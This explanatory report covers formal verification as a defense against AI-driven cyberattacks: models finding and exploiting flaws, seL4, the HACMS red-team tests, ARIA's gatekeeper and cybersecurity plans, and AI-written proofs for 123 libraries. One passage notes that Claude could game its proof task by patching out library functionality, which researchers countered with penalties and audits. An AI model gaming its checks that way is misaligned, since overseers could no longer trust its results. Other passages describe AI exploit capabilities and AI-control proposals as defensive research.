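# Formal verification as a defense against AI-enabled cyberattacks

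## What flaws do AI attackers exploit, and how can a proof rule them out?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the proof covers. Researchers have worked on it for decades, mostly on small, critical pieces of software, because specialists needed years to write the proofs. Using it as a broad defense against cyberattacks is a newer idea, prompted by AI systems becoming good at finding and exploiting software flaws and able to write proofs. If an AI can prove that a program lacks a whole class of flaws, attackers won't find a flaw of that class in it, however fast they search.

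*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a computer system, and an exploit as an attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain unauthorized access. Few people used to have the skills to write exploits, and this protected a good deal of flawed software.

The protection weakened sharply in 2026. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a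 security vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug the code by itself, with separate copies working on different files. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The model improved even more at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

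Later models went further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and according to Thesis9's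 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. These models also cannot break everything. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, and none in the tier above.

In practice, attackers use more ordinary methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is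 set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A proof about a program's code does not stop someone who logs in with a leaked password, but it can help against an attacker who sends data that makes the code misbehave. The classic flaw that allows this is the memory error.

### Memory errors

Programmers write most operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which let code read or write almost any memory address it computes. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If it copies in more data than the buffer holds, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the address where the processor will continue when the current function ends. An attacker who controls the excess bytes can then choose what the machine does next. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it should not.

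Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old overflow of this kind in the code that FreeBSD, another operating system, uses to serve files over a network. The code copied data from an incoming packet into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which left room for 96. The only length check used a limit of 400, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes of their choosing past the end. Two standard defenses were absent. The compiler adds a guard value that reveals overwriting, but under FreeBSD's settings it did so only for buffers of characters, and this one held integers. FreeBSD also loads its core at a predictable address. The attack sequence needed over 1,000 bytes and had room for 200, so the model split it across six requests. The attack let anyone on the internet take full control of the server without logging in.

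Memory errors dominate the report by Carlini and colleagues partly because a standard tool confirms them with almost no false alarms and the team knew them well, so the report doesn't show how common each kind of flaw is. Mythos Preview also found many logic bugs, in which the code departs from what its designers required, as when a login function lets in people without permission. These bugs don't involve access to forbidden memory, so automated tools have nothing obvious to flag. Memory-safe languages such as Rust reduce memory errors but do not eliminate them. Mythos Preview found one in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that keeps cloud customers' workloads apart, in code that had to handle raw memory directly.

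### From testing to proof

Fuzzing is the usual automated hunt for memory errors: testers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, gets a great deal of it. A flaw survived there for 16 years all the same. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the slices of each video frame, and in one table it uses the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owns a position. Real video has a handful of slices per frame. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one real slice gets that reserved number, and the decoder takes a nonexistent neighbor for a real one and writes outside its buffer. (The researchers thought this one would be hard to turn into a working exploit.)

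Testing checks only the inputs someone tries. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. A proof can cover them all at once because it reasons about an arbitrary input. The proof starts from a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do.

Suppose a program stores a message in a 64-byte buffer: first a 24-byte header, then n bytes of data, where the sender chooses n. Before copying anything, the program checks that

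24 + n ≤ 64

and rejects the message otherwise. The specification is that every byte it writes must land in positions 0 to 63. For the proof, take any n that passes the check. The header fills positions 0 to 23. Data byte i, counting from 0 to n − 1, goes to position 24 + i, which is at most 24 + n − 1 and so, by the check, at most 63. All the data fit, whatever n the sender picks, and nobody had to try a single value.

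That argument uses ordinary integers. Suppose instead that the machine adds in 8 bits, keeping only the remainder after division by 256. The sender picks n = 250. The true sum is 274, but the machine computes 274 − 256 = 18, and the check passes. The program then copies 250 bytes into the 40 that remain after the header, so 210 of them run past the end. Every n from 232 to 255 also passes the check and overruns the buffer. The proof was valid, but its model of the machine was wrong. If the model had used 8-bit addition, the step from the check to "at most 63" would have failed, with n = 250 as a counterexample. Checking n ≤ 40 directly fixes this because it involves no sum that could wrap around.

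Fuzzing would quickly find an 8-bit version of this mistake, since 24 of the 256 possible lengths trigger it. With 32-bit lengths, still only 24 of the 4.3 billion possible values trigger it, so a tester drawing lengths at random would rarely hit one.

The old OpenBSD flaw came from the same kind of wrap-around. OpenBSD labels the bytes of a network connection with 32-bit numbers and orders any two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This works as long as the two are within 2³¹ of each other. Because a check was missing, an attacker could send a number roughly 2³¹ away, which the code treated as both below one marker and above another, though no number could be both in ordinary arithmetic. The code then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed the machine.

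### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

Proofs about real programs run to many thousands of lines, too many to check by eye. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by a fixed rule from what came before; the proof systems Lean, Rocq and Isabelle each contain one. Finding steps that lead to the goal can be very hard, but the checker only has to confirm that each one is valid. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI." If an AI writes a proof with an invalid step, the checker rejects it, and only some computing time is lost.

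The checker cannot determine whether the specification is the one people needed, and it does not check the model of the machine. The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for it to hold in practice. This includes the checker, the hardware and, in the buffer example, the assumption about how the machine adds.

Proofs also differ in how much they establish. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, a Facebook tool that processes millions of lines of code automatically but proves only narrow properties, such as the absence of certain pointer errors. It takes much more effort to prove functional correctness, which means that a program does exactly what its specification says.

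### seL4

The best-known program with a proof of functional correctness is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part of the system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. As of March 2026, seL4 had 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney (*seL4*, 2026), while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. It is small because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs that run on top of it.

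The central proof shows that the kernel's C code implements its specification. This means the kernel cannot crash, access an array out of bounds or have an overflow like FreeBSD's. Because code can correctly implement an insecure specification, the seL4 team also proved that the specification can enforce three security properties: confidentiality (a program cannot read what it has no right to read), integrity (it cannot change what it has no right to change) and availability (it cannot deny others the resources they are due). For memory, availability comes from an unusual design. When a program asks the kernel for something that takes up memory, it must hand over some of its own, so it cannot use up anyone else's.

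The correctness proof covers the kernel's C code, but the processor runs the binary compiled from it. The kernel's developers use the compiler GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and compilers have bugs. Fisher and colleagues cite a project that found 325 in various C compilers. A separate set of tools therefore proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the correctness proof assumed the C code would. The security properties then hold for the binary without anyone having to trust the compiler.

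The proofs explicitly assume that a small amount of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct, that the team understood the hardware properly, and that the processor behaves as its specification says. The last assumption can be broken by overclocking, radiation, or Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbors. Heiser writes that the proofs' guarantees no longer hold in such cases.

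In March 2026, the proofs applied only to a single processor core, and work on a multicore version was in progress. They did not rule out timing channels, which let a program learn secrets from how long operations take, because the formal description of the hardware omits timing. A version of the kernel for mixed real-time workloads had no proof yet, but Heiser expected one in 2027.

Published figures for the effort this took differ because they include different work. Heiser's 11 person-years cover the first proof of functional correctness, which took 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, and leave out reusable frameworks. Fisher and colleagues also give 11 for the proof, but add 2 for designing and writing the kernel and 9 for improving the proof tools, for a total of 22. ARIA gives about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, without a breakdown, and may be including some of the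 later proofs. These figures work out to roughly 340 to 770 lines of verified code per person-year. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification twice as long takes about four times as much work to verify. AI-written proofs matter so much to the proposal because verification takes this much work.

### HACMS

The main test of such proofs against live attackers is HACMS, a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the 2010s. Its vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. DARPA hired a red team to attack the vehicles as a test and gave it the source code and design documents. The rules barred physical access and attacks on the hardware, which HACMS assumed to be correct.

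The red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The defenders then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code, part of it in Ivory, a language designed to produce memory-safe programs. They proved that the system was memory-safe, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. Those properties fall well short of functional correctness for a whole aircraft, but they were enough to keep the red team out for another six weeks.

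The second phase added seL4 and a harder test. The quadcopter's mission computer now had two compartments, one for the verified security-critical code and one for ordinary Linux with a camera application. The red team received root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera application, once while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks they never got out of the compartment or disturbed the flight. Boeing's helicopter, which had a similar setup, also withstood the attacks. DARPA later invited visitors to the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and according to Heiser nobody succeeded.

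The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less positive than the account by Fisher and colleagues, some of whom worked at DARPA. *The Fracture Project* credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack." But the red team reported flaws after each phase and the defenders fixed many of them, so the improvement came partly from repeated attack as well as from proof. Vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, much of which the program had left out of scope, and some arose because non-experts misunderstood what a tool guaranteed. Others came from the specifications. Fisher and colleagues describe a demonstration in which neither a malicious mechanic nor a sabotaged camera could push the helicopter out of its permitted zone, yet Draper Laboratory lists a breach of such a boundary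 on one of the air vehicles. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its specification poorly modeled how fast the vehicle could slow down.

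## Who proposes verified software as a defense, and what would they build?

HACMS protected a few vehicles, and specialists wrote its proofs by hand. Two groups now want AI to write such proofs for much more software. One formed around Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. The other is ARIA, which has given its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. Both groups began with a plan for controlling advanced AI and have chosen ordinary software as a first step.

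### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) assume that AI will eventually match or beat the best human hackers. They therefore want guarantees that hold against an attacker smarter than any person. They think only mathematics can provide such guarantees, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length, while the checker for Metamath, an existing proof system, takes 300 lines of Python. AI can shorten the search by splitting a goal into smaller ones. If a proof has 2n symbols with two options for each, a blind search covers 2²ⁿ candidates. If the AI guesses a correct halfway point, it can search for each half separately, which leaves 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. For n = 20, the search falls from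 1.1 trillion candidates to 2.1 million.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers an algorithm, writes the code and proves that the code meets its specification. People control the specification, and AI helps them notice missing requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro then describe three mechanisms that would turn proofs into a barrier.

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that it satisfies a stated specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for simpler properties, such as type safety, meaning a program never treats one kind of data as another. The supplier sends the proof with the program. The receiving computer already has the specification and a proof checker, and it runs the program only if the proof is valid for that exact program. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the old proof will no longer match it. The operating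 system can also record which proofs it has checked, so it checks each program only once.

Proof-carrying code achieves little if the computer will also run code without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want provably compliant hardware, meaning devices proven to meet a formal specification. One of their examples is a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI, built so that it can run only proof-carrying code.

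Provable contracts extend the idea to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a machine checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the machine carries it out. These contracts are modeled on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release a payment only when set conditions hold. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would make a sequence only after receiving a proof that it was safe. Other contracts would control who may change the rules, perhaps by a vote. In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism example, the plotters would face such a check at every stage, from designing the virus to flying the drones that spread it.

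These mechanisms differ widely in maturity. Programmers can already prove things about code, because a program is a mathematical object, but a chip is a physical object that an attacker can open or sabotage during manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip, where a rare instruction slowly charges it until it opens a backdoor. They list a framework for provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems. They also suggest that devices erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, but acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable a device.

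### The claim about cybersecurity and the claim about AGI

Tegmark and Omohundro list cybersecurity among unsolved problems that are much easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", along with securing blockchains, private communication and critical infrastructure. The specification, which they call "quite easy" to write, is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Keeping intruders out would also stop them from stealing or misusing powerful AI systems.

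The requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is easy to state in English. A proof also needs definitions of "access" and "valid credentials", and a description of everything the computer might be doing at the time. Several of the flaws that remained at the end of HACMS came from such details. Still, the proposal requires only AI that is good at writing code and proofs, and people willing to install the resulting software.

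Their other claim, made in the paper's subtitle, is that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

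Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people should deploy AGI only as proof-carrying code. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, and other AI tools would translate these into ordinary programs. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to block code that arrives without a proof. They compare this to how the US drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe.

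The claim about cybersecurity does not depend on any of this succeeding. A verified login program is useful even if nobody translates a language model into readable code and no government requires proofs. But it would be weak evidence that people could specify and prove the safety of an AGI.

### Verifying Signal

Tegmark (2025) argued for the larger plan again in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that November. He urged developers to have their most powerful networks write verified code, an approach he calls vericoding, instead of assuming that they will deploy the networks themselves. He conjectured that smarter networks will be able to export more of what they know. He also said his collaborators were verifying Signal, which would become "the first ever formally verified messaging app".

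The project went public as Signal Shot on April 21, 2026, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the chief architect of the Lean proof system. Its partners are Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark works on the project, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. They want to verify both the Signal protocol, the rules by which phones agree on keys and encrypt messages, and Signal's Rust implementation of it. As with seL4, the design and the code each need proofs. Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people.

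The work relies on Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into Lean so that people or AI systems can prove things about it. Lean FRO (2026) also lists two libraries of definitions and proved results, Mathlib for mathematics and CSLib for computer science.

The teams have begun with small, low-level parts. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes work on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal and the anonymity network Tor use. Workshop slides by Tegmark (2026) list functions from SPQR, the part of Signal that protects continuing conversations against future quantum computers. These functions add, subtract and multiply in the code's special arithmetic, or convert polynomials to and from bytes.

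In June 2026, Lean FRO still called the whole project a "moonshot". Two verification companies, Cryspen and Runtime Verification, plan to help (*Software Verification in Lean*, 2026; *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*). Cryspen includes the Signal app in the project's goal, while de Moura mentions only the protocol and its Rust implementation. A messaging app also has to display messages, store them and handle notifications, and a flaw in that code could expose a conversation even if the encryption were perfect. Verifying the protocol and the Rust code would be a large achievement, but it would not produce the verified app that Tegmark promised.

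### ARIA's gatekeeper plan and why it changed

ARIA published its first plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. Under the plan, an AI managing an electricity grid, for example, would propose actions, and a "gatekeeper" would decide whether they went ahead. The gatekeeper would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the grid responds to each action and how uncertain that response is. It would also need a specification of acceptable outcomes, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. A verifier would check a proof that the proposed action meets the specification within the world model.

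The world model is much harder to get right than a model of a processor because it has to cover weather, demand and aging equipment. If the world model is wrong, there can still be a blackout even though the proof is valid, just as the buffer proof failed on a machine with 8-bit addition.

ARIA intended to test gatekeepers in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications, and hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind them. ARIA (2025) planned to award a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning research this needed, but dropped the grant late in the selection process. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, davidad explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He said the abilities the grant was meant to develop would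 probably arrive without it, and that he had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

In May 2026, ARIA published a new thesis by Nora Ammann, who had taken over from davidad as programme director. Ammann repeats that AI had advanced faster than expected, and states that the £18 million went to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. She also gives a political reason that davidad had not mentioned in the interview: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would work on making society more resilient instead. ARIA's programme page adds that its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false. This seriously weakens the original plan, because a gatekeeper does little good if anyone can use an equally capable AI without one.

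Resilience requires no such agreement, because a water company can install verified software whatever other countries and AI developers do. Davidad's leading idea in the November interview was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. He cited HACMS as the precedent. Kathleen Fisher, who had led that program at DARPA, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

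The new thesis still leaves people with the difficult job of checking the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA expects trust to depend mainly on these as AI takes over the proofs, so it funds tools that help people inspect them, for example by showing edge cases and counterexamples.

### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened its £20 million call for cybersecurity projects on May 20, 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build verified software, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one red team to attack what they built. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle.

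ARIA is calling for software that guards an important boundary or that many other systems depend on. This includes components that operators can add to old infrastructure without redesigning it, and foundational software such as operating systems, browsers and compilers. ARIA also wants to secure the systems that run AI models, where an intruder might steal the model or read users' data. It wants to secure proof checkers too, because an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted may stumble on a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof. Every proof that relies on that checker would be in doubt.

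One of ARIA's example targets is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The attacker has no account and can send any bytes to the server. The minimum project covers the code that reads incoming packets, sets up the encrypted connection and handles the login. The most ambitious version is a complete server that administrators could install in place of their current one.

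The specification is much longer than Tegmark and Omohundro's sentence about credentials. It requires the server to either process every possible input according to the SSH standard or reject it. Malformed input must never cause a memory error. The server may move from one stage of a connection to the next only as the standard permits. It may open a session only after an authorized user has completed a valid login.

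All this must hold even when events interrupt each other. In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw called regreSSHion in OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH server. When a login attempt timed out, the server interrupted its work to run cleanup code that was unsafe at that moment, and an attacker who timed this well could take full control of the machine. A proof that covered only one event at a time would miss such a flaw. The example assumes that the operating system kernel and the basic cryptographic functions are correct, so they belong to the trusted base.

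Blue teams spend the first six weeks of each cycle building and verifying. The red team, which can watch their work throughout, attacks in the seventh week. In the eighth, the blue teams study its report and choose their next target with ARIA. No organization may serve on both sides. The projects run from September 2026 to November 2027, long enough for at most eight cycles.

ARIA's red team will have one week to attack several systems at once, while the HACMS red team had six weeks in each phase. ARIA's team can prepare while the blue teams build, and it can use AI. But a system that survives that week will have passed a weaker test than the HACMS quadcopter did, unless AI has made the attackers several times faster.

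Blue teams keep the rights to their software but must publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders can see what a team proved and look for what it left out.

By mid-October 2026, ARIA had reported that it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. That is more than the six blue teams and one red team it had originally allowed for. It did not name the teams, and on December 3 it was still promising to announce them "in the coming months". The call remains open, with reviews every quarter.

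### Proving or patching

ARIA justifies this spending by arguing that proof could reverse the advantage attackers usually have in cyber conflict. Attackers have that advantage today because they need only one series of flaws that works, while defenders have to secure every way in. ARIA blames this on how people build software, and thinks it can change for pure cyber attacks, which work only by sending data to running code and which it estimates make up 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Such an attack needs an input that makes the program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers specify exactly what the program may do, and a proof shows that it stays within those limits on every input, no such input exists.

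The argument holds only if the specification captures everything the designers intended. ARIA hires a red team because the specification may miss something and the trusted base may contain false assumptions. Attackers can also target a lower layer, such as the compiled program or the processor. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose, so proofs often have no formal description to build on. ARIA wants to extend proofs down to the hardware, but says this will take new research.

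Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Anthropic have argued for a simpler approach, in which AI finds bugs and developers patch them. This works on existing software, including tens of millions of lines of code that have no formal specification. Developers can search their code before releasing it, which gives them a head start on attackers. Each version of a program also has a finite number of flaws, and enough searching might find nearly all of them. Over two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

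Tegmark and Omohundro point out that testing cannot show that no problems remain, so developers never know when they are done. New code also brings new flaws.

A more immediate problem is fixing all the flaws the AI finds. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, unfixed flaws pile up, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws before fixes reach users.

Busy maintainers also have to accept the verified software, and replacing a component is a much bigger change than applying a patch. They would have to study the specification, test the new component's speed and update the proof whenever they changed the code. But one replacement could remove a whole class of flaws that they would otherwise fix one by one.

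That trade-off looks good for an SSH server, which follows a published standard and protects a great many machines. It looks much worse for an entire browser, where patching is the only realistic option for now. ARIA's call fits this division fairly well, since it includes browsers but focuses mainly on the parts that enforce a boundary, such as the sandbox that confines a web page's code. ARIA also judges teams on whether anyone is likely to use what they build. If a team has taken no steps toward deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA can require it to release the software openly or reassign the commercial rights.

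## Can AI write the proofs for software that people use?

ARIA expects teams of two to four people to verify useful software in eight-week cycles. That makes sense only if AI has made proofs far easier to produce, because writing them by hand takes a lot of work, and the work seems to grow faster than the program does.

The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* tries to estimate how much faster. It uses the same relation as Heiser, between effort and the square of the specification's length. In parts of seL4, the specification was roughly proportional to the code, so effort would also grow with the square of code size. If a project of L lines took P person-years, a project of n lines would take

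P × (n / L)²

person-years. The essay uses seL4 as its reference, with 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so it would take a hundred times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times faster, 200 person-years would remain, which is five years for a team of 40. For the 40 million lines of Linux, the formula gives 320 million person-years.

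This estimate treats the program as a single block. Suppose instead that its 100,000 lines form ten modules of 10,000 lines, and that the proof of each module relies only on the specifications of the others. Each proof then takes 20 person-years, for a total of 200 plus the work of fitting the modules together. In general, splitting a program into k equal modules divides the estimate by k. However, the modules need short specifications and must not modify each other's data. This is hard to arrange in a kernel, where many functions work on the same data.

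The estimate also rests on very little data. Its effort figure comes from one kernel, and its link between code and specification comes from parts of the same kernel. It leaves out the effort of writing the specification. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems, the largest of which had hundreds of thousands of lines. These systems took dedicated teams "multiple person-years", which is very unlikely to mean the 8,000 that the formula gives for 200,000 lines. So the formula is probably too pessimistic for programs that divide easily into parts, or for proofs of properties weaker than functional correctness.

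The essay predicted that AI would speed up verification by a factor of three to ten over the next few years. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann was more optimistic, arguing in *Prediction* (2025) that proof writing suits language models unusually well because a proof checker catches their mistakes.

At the time, most of the evidence came from small vericoding exercises, in which a model receives a specification and writes both the program and its proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collected 12,504 specifications. Language models solved 82% of those in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof itself. These exercises omit much of what makes real software difficult, including the existing code around a function. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement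 Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing repository. Two studies from autumn 2026 verified whole compiled programs.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

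The libraries had no formal specifications, and writing 123 of them would have taken a long time. But all the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so each already had at least one fuzz harness. A fuzz harness is a short program that passes each generated input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same harness into a theorem stating that it doesn't crash on any input.

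*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes the method in detail. A compiler first turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set. The compiler adds checks that make the program crash as soon as it accesses memory wrongly, so proving that it never crashes also proves that it is memory-safe. Software then generates the entire specification by combining the program with Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and Linux. Finally, Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.

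If Claude finds a real bug along the way, it patches the library, and the software generates a new specification for the patched program. Claude could easily cheat by patching out the program's functionality, because a program that does nothing never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

For each of 239 harnesses, the theorem guarantees that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The guarantee holds however the modeled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. Some harnesses also test that the library gives correct results. For example, a harness may compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original,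 in which case the theorem also guarantees that the two match.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody needs to read them, but generating them takes a lot of computing. Lim and colleagues say that verification must use fewer tokens, the units of text that a model produces, among other improvements, before it becomes as routine as fuzzing.

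Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These fixes may be the most immediate benefit for defenders, since they help users who never run the verified RISC-V programs.

Two smaller experiments proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard, as OpenNET reports. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the mismatches were known edge cases.

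### How much of each library the proofs cover

The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to programs that are single-threaded, use a fixed amount of memory, and are statically linked, meaning that each program contains its own copy of all the code it needs. Anthropic and Theorem could not prove every target they tried and have published the specifications of the unproven ones. By November, they had released proofs for 32 libraries.

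Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for over a decade, object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. It usually calls a few of the library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof doesn't cover any other use. Their example is a made-up library that opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte block and then tries to read 40 more, only 24 are left. But the library checks the request against the full 64 bytes, so it copies 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz harness reads only once, starting at position 0, where the mistake is harmless. One can therefore prove that the harness never crashes, even though an ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

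They examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, the fuzz harness called 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The share was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for the data-format library cJSON. These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because one call to a parsing function can run a large part of a library. Harness authors also tend to choose functions that handle data from outside, which are the ones an attacker can most easily reach. Still, calling a library "verified" is misleading when the theorem covers only one way of using it.

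Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of commands. In the example, one byte selects open, read or close, and the next byte supplies a length. The harness skips any call that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening. The inputs therefore cover every legitimate order of calls and never misuse the library. They had an AI workflow write such harnesses for all 29 libraries and checked them by hand. The harnesses reached 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them found new bugs.

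But proving things about these harnesses is much harder. The prover can no longer follow one fixed series of calls, so it has to find an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every permitted call preserves. In the example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. The faulty check breaks this invariant, so an attempted proof would expose the bug. In a real library, the invariant has to describe complicated data structures that persist from one call to the next. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as proof challenges for others.

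The choice of RISC-V is another limitation, since most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have begun work on x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof that follows a Linux program from launch to exit. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which brings in a lot of heavily optimized code. For example, the routine glibc used to compare two strings on the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent routine in Anthropic and Theorem's simpler setup has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

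The team started in mid-September and published on October 30, so x86 seems to be within reach. But the result is narrow, because it assumes one particular processor model, a single thread and static linking, and it allows the program to crash during startup, before its own code begins. It is also far smaller in scale than 123 libraries.

### The xv6 kernel

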